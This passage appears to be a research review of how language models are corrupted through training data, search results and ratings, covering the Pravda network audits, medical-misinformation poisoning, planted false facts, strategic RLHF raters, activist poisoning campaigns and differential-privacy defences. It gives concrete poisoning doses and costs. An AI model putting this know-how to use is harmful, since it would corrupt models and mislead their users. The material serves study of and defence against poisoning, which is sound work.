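The best-known dispute concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) argued that the network's real audience was AI models. Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the rest, The Decoder reported.

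*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found much less repetition. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. How often the chatbots cited Pravda sites depended strongly on the type of question.

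| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely reported claims, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Detailed claims modelled on Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda sites when they find little else. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, for not publishing its full questions or scoring rules, and for counting answers even when they flagged the claim as disinformation.

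The choice of topics cannot explain the whole gap between the two audits. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate on those questions would have been 13%, far below NewsGuard's 33.5%. The scoring and the wording of the questions probably account for much of the difference. The audits also tested different sets of chatbots, and developers had almost seven weeks to make changes after NewsGuard published its results and before the later test.

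The Harvard study supports the data-void explanation more strongly for Pravda citations than for false answers. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited a Pravda site, and only four false answers from any chatbot used a Pravda link as support. The other 17 may have come from other websites, training data or hallucination. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 Pravda citations, so the way a product searches also affects how often it cites these sites.

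Data voids and deliberate manipulation can occur together, because a void explains why a chatbot finds a page, not why someone wrote it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets voids, because it translates material in bulk whether or not other media cover the subject, but they cannot rule it out. Pravda publishes millions of articles, so it will also fill some voids by accident.

Other Russian operators do seem to have planned to exploit particular gaps in coverage. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The company planned sites resembling Wikipedia, including one about Armenian politics, to influence search engines and chatbots. It created at least three, which their hosting provider later blocked.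 The documents are evidence of intent but do not establish that any chatbot changed its answers.

### What newer audits find

Audits from 2026 also report very different rates, partly because they choose their questions differently.

GDI, an organisation that studies online disinformation, tested two chatbots with web search in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked only about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered, such as the supposed capture of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. These figures include answers that repeated the claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. When asked about Volnoye eight times, Mistral gave answers ranging from finding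 no evidence of the capture to stating it as settled fact.

The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a sanctioned Russian foundation, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% rebutted them.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) is the largest of the three audits and reports the lowest rate. Its system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers on propaganda themes agreed with the Kremlin's account, and the rate was lower still on ordinary news questions.

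These results fit the idea that a publisher's share of a topic matters, since the rates are highest where the auditors sought out thinly covered topics. The differences between audits don't measure that effect, because each audit used its own scoring method. Differences within a single audit, such as the absence of Pravda citations on widely reported claims, are better evidence. But none of these audits reports how the answers changed as the number of genuine pages about a claim rose.

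GDI also tried removing the suspect publishers by excluding 191 sites from Claude's searches. The number of cases in which the search results contained one of those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed between the two conditions (10 and 13), possibly because other sites carried the same claims. Golebiewski and boyd warned in 2018 that removing bad pages achieves little unless someone supplies good ones, because new bad pages can take their place.

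### Medical misinformation in training data

Researchers at New York University studied false information that enters a model through training in a paper published in Nature Medicine in January 2025. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone, describes the study for the hospital. The team used The Pile, a public training corpus, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reported that the corpus contained over 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents.

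The team had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation and substituted it for 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered corpus made more harmful statements about both the targeted subjects and other medical subjects. When the researchers lowered the share of misinformation to 0.001% of all training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. Clean models make medical errors too, so that figure alone doesn't show how much harm the poisoning added. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports an increase in harmful completions of 4.8%.

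The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. Instruction tuning and changes to the prompt did not repair them.

Many sources cover medicine, so the result seems to conflict with the claim that the attacker's share of the text on a topic determines whether poisoning works. If the 60 topics were equally common, each would appear in about 0.075% of documents, and a dose of 0.001% aimed at one topic would be only about 1.3% of the text on it. But most genuine documents about a drug do not discuss the specific falsehood an attacker plants. The relevant comparison may be with the few documents that contradict that falsehood, and the attacker's share could be much larger there. Predictions based on topic share therefore depend on how narrowly the topic is defined. They also fail to explain why the damage spread to other medical subjects.

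The study barely addresses whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned articles or their share of the training data. The team estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. At 500 tokens per article, that is 0.001% of the training data, so the estimate assumes that the required share stays constant as the training data grows. If the required number stays nearly constant, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 40,000 is too high.

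The proposed defence is a program that picks out medical terms in a model's answer and checks the stated relationships between them against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established links such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages in the test. Its F1 score, which combines the fraction of harmful passages caught with the fraction of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one alarm in five was false. Harmful passages are presumably rarer in ordinary use than in the test, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

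A check against a knowledge graph works whether a falsehood came from training or from a web search. It is likely to be weakest on obscure subjects, because the graph has gaps where the medical literature does.

### Varying the false share of a topic

Other experiments plant false facts and control how much true text accompanies them. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued training existing models on paired true and false versions of the same facts, in varying proportions. When 50% to 100% of the versions were false, more than 55% of answers changed from correct to false. The answers changed abruptly, not gradually as an average would. Of the training experiments covered here, this one gives the most direct evidence that topic share matters, although its models already knew the facts before the further training.

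Text that comes late in training can evidently outweigh a much larger body of earlier text. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as Berlin being the capital of France. With 1,000 statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. The web surely contains far more than 1,000 statements that Paris is the capital, so the false statements were a tiny share of the models' total training text on the subject.

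However, the earlier knowledge had not disappeared. Tian and Rizoiu also had each model answer seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed program used the answers to pick one of eight possible capitals. Training on the false claim made the program pick the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. An auditor who asked only the direct question would have greatly overestimated the effect on this task.

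Their second experiment used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts had reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police said 183 people had faced legal action over fires, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting them. The researchers added 100 passages based on the false posts to further training text, where they made up 1.76% of the tokens. After this training, the models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, although most of the questions had not mentioned arson. They did so in one of 36 answers after training on neutral text and three of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts.

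The effect appeared in 42% of answers, far above the 1.76% share of the tokens. This is evidence against a bound based on the whole dataset, but the three runs varied widely, from two to eight false answers out of 12.

Adding training documents about a topic increases belief only up to a point. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the number of training documents for each of 40 false facts. The belief rate in Qwen3-8B was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. In the simple counting model, if one document carried 8% of the weight, 100 would carry about 90%. The belief rate instead levelled off at about a third, so something other than the number of competing documents limited what the model came to believe.

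### Small languages and state media

A whole language can have few contributors. In 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia, much of it in English with altered spelling. His articles were a negligible share of the text on the web but a large share of the text labelled as Scots. They could damage a model's command of Scots more than its knowledge of facts, because text in other languages can correct a false date but doesn't show how people write Scots. It is unclear how much the articles affected any particular model, since measuring this would require training the model with and without them.

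Researchers know more about Chinese, a large language with an unusually powerful contributor, the Chinese state. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, a public multilingual training corpus, for text that overlaps with state-scripted articles or with content from a Communist Party study app. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese-language part. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, which documents the method, reports that this is 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia.

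The state's share is much higher on some subjects, reaching 8% to 24% for Xi Jinping and the Party's central institutions, according to yaqil's *The Register That Trained the Chatbots*. A figure for the whole corpus would therefore understate the state's presence on these subjects by a factor of 5 to 15.

The researchers also ran pretraining experiments and audited commercial models, and concluded that state media in the training data influence how models discuss politics. In a later test, one of them, Messing, found that newer models complete memorised state-media phrases more often than the models in the paper did. The evidence supports the view that a contributor's share of the text on a subject matters more than its share of the corpus, but does not establish that influence rises in proportion to that share. The state may also have influenced many documents that the search for matching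 phrases missed.

A small language can even be an advantage for chatbots that search the web. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that researchers at a NATO centre in Riga asked four AI applications 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. They collected 18,263 answers over ten weeks and checked which ones cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced.

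| Language of the question | Answers citing a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | Answers citing a source directly owned by one |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4% | 1.4% |

Latvian has by far the fewest speakers of the three, but Latvian media cover their own elections closely, and Russian state media publish mainly in Russian. The results seem to depend on who writes about a subject in the language of the question. The study counted citations, so an answer that cited a state outlet to correct it counted the same as one that repeated its claims.

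## From attackers to ordinary people who misreport their preferences

Most of the contributors described so far try to corrupt a model or spread propaganda. Ordinary raters and users usually want something more modest, such as shorter answers, a friendlier tone or politics closer to their own. Some might exaggerate to get it, for example by giving a thumbs-down to a good answer because it is slightly too long.

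The attack results may also apply to ordinary people who misreport their preferences, because a dishonest vote has the same effect on training whatever the voter's motive. By the earlier bound on what a lie can gain, the 39-point shift that Hillel and colleagues produced with 100 votes could be worth up to 39% of the difference between the liar's best and worst outcomes.

### One rater who exaggerates

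In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues study raters who lie only to get a model they like. They examine methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately and then look for the model that best suits the group. A rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's numerical features, and each rater has their own weights. One existing method adds up everyone's scores and chooses the answer with the highest total.

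Suppose two raters judge two styles of answer. Style A has 0.5 units of detail and 0.5 of warmth, and style B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth, and each gives that quality a weight of 1.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true score | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true score | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
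| First rater's score after pretending to dislike warmth (weight −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the group's choice from A to B. The first rater's true score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. Another existing method maximises the score of the least satisfied rater. It has a similar weakness, because a rater can pretend to be the least satisfied.

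In a more extreme example, one rater's lie about a feature that nobody cares about ruins the outcome for the other raters. There are eleven raters, and the maximum weight is 10. Ten of them care only about usefulness, with a weight of 1, and the eleventh cares only about mentions of a hobby. Answer A scores 0.9999 on usefulness and zero on everything else. Answer B scores zero on usefulness, 0.01 on hobby mentions and 0.99995 on semicolons.

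If everyone is honest, A wins by 9.999 to 0.01. The eleventh rater then claims to care only about semicolons, with a weight of 10, which raises B's total to 9.9995. B wins, and the winner's true total falls from 9.999 to 0.01. Shrinking the trace of the hobby makes the result worse, so Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that one strategic rater can make the learned model almost arbitrarily bad.

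The eleventh rater could tell this lie without stating a weight by choosing the answer with more semicolons almost every time, because the method infers strong preferences from consistent choices. The lie works only because the other ten have mild preferences. If each of them had also given usefulness a weight of 10, A's total would have been about 100.

The lie raises the average weight on semicolons from 0 to 0.91, one eleventh of the maximum, which matches the rater's share. The proportional bound therefore holds for the average weights but fails for the model's behaviour, because choosing the highest total creates a threshold, as in Pai and Roth's example of the beach and the mountains.

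### Replacing the sum with a median

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total score in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. By this theorem, if a voting rule has at least three possible outcomes and nobody can manipulate it, the same voter always gets their way.

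Such a dictatorship can greatly reduce the total value that raters get from the chosen answer. Suppose one of ten raters is the dictator. The dictator's favourite answer is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to the others, while the dictator's second choice is worth nearly 1 to all ten. The rule picks the favourite, so the total value is about 1, when the second choice would have given nearly 10.

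Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates every rater's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under a cautious estimate of those medians. In the semicolon example, ten raters report a weight of 0 and one reports 10, so the median is 0 and the lie has no effect.

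Under the assumption, only the sign of each median matters, because the model gives people as much of a feature as possible if its median is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. A rater in the majority already gets what they want, and one in the minority can't change the sign by exaggerating, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the other values are. But real features are often linked (detailed answers are rarely short), and both examples above also violate the assumption.

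The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights can change a sign. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss compared with the best possible model is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. To keep the second term constant when going from 10 to 100 raters, a developer needs 100 times as many comparisons from each rater, or 1,000 times as many in total.

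A median also ignores how strongly people feel. If six raters slightly dislike emojis (weight −0.1) and five love them (weight 10), the median is −0.1 and the model avoids emojis. The bound on the loss relies on the median being close to the mean, which is not true in such cases.

### Standard RLHF as a vote on each question

Standard RLHF pools all comparisons without using the raters' identities. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion about this method in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They too assume that preferences are weighted sums of fixed features, and also that each choice between two answers comes up as often in use as in training. They prove that, under these assumptions, the trained model benefits or harms each person exactly as much as a lottery that picks one of each question's raters at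 random and follows that person's choice.

If raters always choose the answer they prefer, the lottery amounts to a vote on each question, and each answer's probability equals its share of the votes. This vote is strategyproof, because voting for the answer you like less only makes it more likely.

A rater's weight in each vote is their share of the ratings on that question, just as the relevant share in the counting model is the share of data on the topic. If every rater covers all questions equally, someone who supplies 50 of a million ratings has a weight of 0.005%. If all 50 are on an obscure question with 60 ratings, their weight on that question is 83%.

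Real raters don't always choose the answer they prefer, especially when two answers are nearly as good. In the simplest case, with one question and two answers, the model gives answer A with probability

$$P(A)=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-d_i}}$$

where $w_i$ is rater $i$'s weight and $d_i$ is the number of points by which they prefer A. A rater with a one-point preference honestly chooses A 73% of the time. By choosing it every time, a rater with a weight of 1% raises A's probability by 0.27 percentage points.

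Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this kind of exaggeration always benefits the rater, but that the gain is proportional to the rater's weight. Raters with strong preferences can exaggerate only a little, since a rater with a five-point preference already chooses the same answer 99.3% of the time.

Small individual gains can still add up to a large change. Suppose 20 of 100 raters prefer A by five points and 80 prefer B by one point. The group gains more from A, by 100 points to 80. With honest ratings, the model gives A 41% of the time. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the result is the strategyproof vote, and A's probability falls to 20%. Nobody can then gain by lying further, but the model no longer has any information about how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that a vote of this kind lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit in four datasets,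 including one from 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers.

The two papers differ in how the model turns preferences into answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that always choose the best-scoring option, whereas the model in the other paper answers roughly in proportion to the votes. RLHF can behave like either, depending on the penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum of the PPO objective, the odds of A over B are proportional to $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ turns small differences in reward into large differences in odds.

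Suppose ratings favour A by 51% to 49% and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. A's lead in reward is then $\ln(51/49)$, or 0.04. The table shows how often the fully trained model gives answer A.

| Ratings in favour of A | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 98% |
| 49% | 49% | 2% |

With the smaller penalty, a 2% change in the ratings nearly reverses the model's behaviour. A few people who exaggerate could therefore have a large effect on a question that divides raters almost equally, even though many others have rated it.

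Manipulation can also return when a model chooses among more than two answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats on each ballot. Suppose two raters prefer A to B to C, and three prefer B to A to C. B wins by 8 points to 7. If the first two pretend to prefer C to B, B drops to 6 points and A wins.

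*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, including ones that choose whichever option beats every other in a direct comparison. In this example, after the lie, B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so such a rule would still choose B.

### How misreporters differ from attackers

Honest people rarely type a backdoor's trigger, so their data do little to counteract it. But someone who wants shorter answers wants them on everyday questions. Thousands of other people rate answers to those questions, and many of them prefer more detail.

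Attackers also optimise their data, whereas ordinary users rate whatever answers they are shown. Guo and colleagues, for example, screened their poisoned problems, and Hillel and colleagues designed their prompts.

Many raters probably don't know enough to manipulate a model effectively. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* calls annotators strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but companies reveal little about how they combine ratings with other signals. A user who presses thumbs-down may not know whether the company will train on that rating.

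Distorted ratings need not be strategic either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many ratings express no stable preference. In experiments on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's harmfulness judgment for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent ratings were skewed in particular directions, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not cancel out the skew. A developer might mistake this skew for manipulation.

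These objections are convincing when someone wants a general change in tone or length, but weaker when few other people rate answers on the subject. A small company's owner who upvotes every flattering answer about the company may face almost no opposing votes. The owner's weight in the voting model could then be close to 1, and the owner would need no trigger or technical skill.

The weak open-ended results of Hillel and colleagues suggest that even on such a subject, a rater has less control than an author. Someone who writes web pages can describe the subject directly, and if nobody else covers it, the backdoor experiments are the closer comparison.

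### Evidence that people rate strategically

People change their feedback when they think an algorithm is learning from it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, asked 750 people to listen to songs on a custom music player. The researchers told some participants that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second.

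The researchers also told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These participants behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of all participants described behaving strategically on real platforms. Some said they ignored songs they liked so that the platform would not recommend too many similar ones.

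This supports the view that people change their behavior when they know how a system uses their feedback. But users of a personal recommendation system get the full benefit of their own strategy, whereas one person's ratings usually have little effect on a shared chatbot. Strategic rating may therefore be much rarer with shared chatbots.

Experiments with the ultimatum game suggest that self-interest is not the only motive. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to teach an AI. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often,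 even though this cost them money. They kept doing so after learning that their choices no longer trained it.

A bound on what people can gain by lying may not deter someone who acts on principle. But these participants may have been showing the AI a standard they sincerely endorsed, in which case they weren't misreporting. WashU reports that Treiman found their concern for fairness encouraging but warned that "other people might have different agendas".

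Neither group of researchers studied people who rate a shared language model, and there seems to be no comparable measurement of such raters. One test would be to tell some raters that their choices will train a public chatbot and others that their choices won't be used. If the first group's choices were more extreme than the second's, the experiment would also show how much people exaggerate compared with how much they could.

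### Campaigns by people who write the data

There is clearer evidence of people trying to corrupt the text models learn from. In January 2026, activists launched Poison Fountain, which gives website owners links to faulty code that they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's aim of inflicting "damage on machine intelligence systems" and adds that it is unclear how many sites will take part or how easily companies will filter out the code.

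Lowering a model's average performance is difficult. Halder and colleagues found that the harm depends on the poisoned share of the data, so the campaign would have to keep growing as training corpora grow.

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai instead promote specific false claims, including that US Vice President JD Vance died of rabies. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search answers stated that both Vance and President Trump had died of the disease. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes this partly to the campaign and partly to the AI's faulty connections between sources. The error appeared in search results, so it is not evidence that the group corrupted any model's training. It does fit the data-void pattern, because reputable sites have little reason to write about an illness a politician never had.

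Some companies try to influence AI answers to promote their products, not to damage the model. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes peptide sellers who flooded a Reddit forum for "biohackers" with posts for this purpose. These sellers have some of an attacker's advantages because they can write their own text on a subject that few independent sources cover.

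None of these campaigns relied on ratings. The Reddit poisoning group had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). If one in a hundred of them cast a single dishonest vote on the same claim, they would supply 460 votes, more than four times the 100 that Hillel and colleagues used in their experiment.

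## Guarantees stated per share and guarantees stated per item

Developers cannot know in advance how many people will cast dishonest votes or plant documents, or what they will want. Some training methods come with a mathematical guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. Researchers state that size as either a share of the data or a number of items, and this choice determines whether the guarantee helps against a few hundred planted documents in a huge corpus.

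### Bounds that depend on the corrupted share

Robust statistics is the study of how to draw sound conclusions from partly false data. Its standard model, which *Computationally Efficient Robust Estimation of Sparse Functionals* (2017) traces to Huber's work in the 1960s, treats the data as a mixture:

$$(1-\eta)P+\eta Q$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the clean data, $\eta$ is the corrupted fraction, and $Q$ can be anything the attacker likes.

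The median, which does not depend on how extreme the false values are, has a typical error bound. Suppose the clean values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the attacker makes every false value enormous. Half of all values must lie below the median, and all of those are clean, so the median moves up by

$$s\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\eta)}\right)\approx 1.25\,\eta s$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion of the bell curve into a position on it. The shift is $0.14s$ if 10% of the values are false and $0.013s$ if 1% are, and it vanishes as $\eta$ approaches zero.

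Estimating many quantities at once is harder. With a separate median for each of $d$ quantities, the combined error can grow with $\sqrt{d}$, which is 1,000 for a million quantities. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes the first efficient methods that avoid this growth. Under suitable assumptions about the clean data, such methods tolerate corruption of a constant fraction of the data for any $d$. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) reduced the amount of data they need.

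*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) applies the same model to ratings. It bounds how much worse the trained system performs than the best possible one. The bound is nearly proportional to $\eta$ if the data cover all situations well, and proportional to $\eta^{1/4}$ under a weaker condition. If one rating in 10,000 is false, these terms are about 0.0001 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

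These bounds limit an average, so they can hold even if a backdoor works perfectly. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves a bound of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{\zeta}{n}$$

on the lost reward, again without constants, where $n$ is the number of items and $\zeta$ is the total corruption. With 10 billion items and a corruption of 250, the second term is only 0.000000025. The first term, which allows for ordinary error, is 0.00001. A backdoor that ruins one answer in a million costs an average of 0.000001, a tenth of the ordinary error that the bound already permits.

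More data would shrink both terms, but such results also depend on how well the data cover the situations the system will encounter. Clean data do not cover a trigger that only the attacker uses. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) makes a similar point about earlier guarantees for classifiers, which concern average accuracy on test data that resemble the clean training data and do not apply to any specific input.

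### Differential privacy for one item and for 250

Differential privacy can limit pointwise influence. A training method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one item, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\le \exp(\varepsilon)\,P(M(D')\in S)$$

The answer to a prompt depends on the data only through the trained model, so the same limit applies to the probability of any answer to any prompt, including a prompt that contains a trigger.

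Developers usually achieve this by changing the training step. The program computes the adjustment each item in a batch would make to the parameters, shrinks any adjustment larger than a fixed size $C$, sums the adjustments and adds random noise. With enough noise, nobody can tell from the model whether a particular item was in the data.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) shows how the protection weakens when an attacker controls $k$ items. They change the clean dataset into the poisoned one, one item at a time. Each change can multiply a probability by at most $\exp(\varepsilon)$, so all $k$ changes together can multiply it by at most $\exp(k\varepsilon)$.

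| Poisoned items | Factor if $\varepsilon=2$ | Factor if $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Factor if $\varepsilon=0.004$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 1.004 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 2.0 | 1.03 |
| 250 | $\exp(500)$, about $10^{217}$ | 72 billion | 2.7 |

A factor of $\exp(500)$ guarantees nothing, since no probability can exceed 1. The bound stops being useful with far fewer planted items. If a clean model writes gibberish once in a million answers, then at $\varepsilon=2$ the bound allows six planted items to raise the rate to 16%, and seven to raise it to 100%.

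A developer needs $\varepsilon=0.004$ to keep the factor for 250 items at $\exp(1)$, or about 2.7. The gibberish would then appear at most 2.7 times in a million answers. The same setting gives much less protection when the planted answer is already plausible. An answer's probability could rise from 30% to 74%, because the combined probability of the other answers could fall by a factor of 2.7, from 70% to 26%. Limiting every such shift to 10 percentage points requires $\varepsilon=0.0008$, which corresponds to the cap of 0.0004 per example that lowered accuracy by about 7 points in Feldman's long-tail model.

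Large models usually have a weaker form of the guarantee, which adds a small constant $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the definition. This added term also grows with group size, reaching about $430\delta$ for 250 items at $\varepsilon=0.004$.

The simple group formula can overestimate the possible damage. In experiments, Ma and colleagues' attacks on two simple private learning methods did less damage than the theory allowed. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives tighter limits for groups. It also corrects an earlier analysis that left out how a larger group can cause a larger change in each training step. Its experiments cover only two small image datasets, and the developer has to train many models to estimate how often each answer wins.

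### VaultGemma

To test the tradeoffs of differential privacy at scale, Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, privately from the start on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens with $\varepsilon\le 2$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$.

A sequence is a smaller unit than a contributor, and often smaller than a document. A page of 10,240 tokens fills ten sequences, so the factor for that page alone is $\exp(20)$, or nearly 500 million. The training mix also repeated some documents up to seven times, and each copy of a sequence counts as a separate unit.

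A rough calculation from the published settings shows more clearly than the enormous factors do how a group's combined effect can exceed the noise. The dataset contains about 12.7 billion sequences, and training used 100,000 batches of about 518,000 sequences, so each sequence would appear about four times. A sequence that pushed the parameters in one direction with the maximum strength $C$ every time would push them by about $4C$ in total. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of $0.614C$ per batch and about $194C$ over the whole run, which hides the push. But 250 sequences pushing the same way would add up to about $1{,}020C$, five times the noise. Real poisoned text would probably push less consistently, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

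In Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that, in practice, the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence but can generally learn one that appears in many.

A later test showed the same weakness with repeated text. Google had prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training samples and found no memorised continuations. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested passages that occur at least five times in The Pile. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained similarly but without differential privacy and has twice as many parameters. Neither test involved poisoned data, but an attacker who plants many similar pages relies on the same kind of repetition.

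The guarantee also came with a large loss of accuracy. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |
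| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google puts VaultGemma about five years behind ordinary models. The loss is greatest on trivia, as expected from the argument about rare examples. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 recipe. The gap is also smaller on some other tests. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of the models' writing about science, and VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B.

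That study, from September 2026, still used VaultGemma as its private model. Other recent work applies differential privacy to later training stages. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents tools for private fine-tuning, and *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) tests private training on preference data at $\varepsilon=1$. These methods leave the pretraining data unprotected. Hillel and colleagues used 100 dishonest votes in their fake-news experiment. Even for the preference ratings, the factor for that many votes at $\varepsilon=1$ is $\exp(100)$, or about $10^{43}$.

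### Votes among separately trained models

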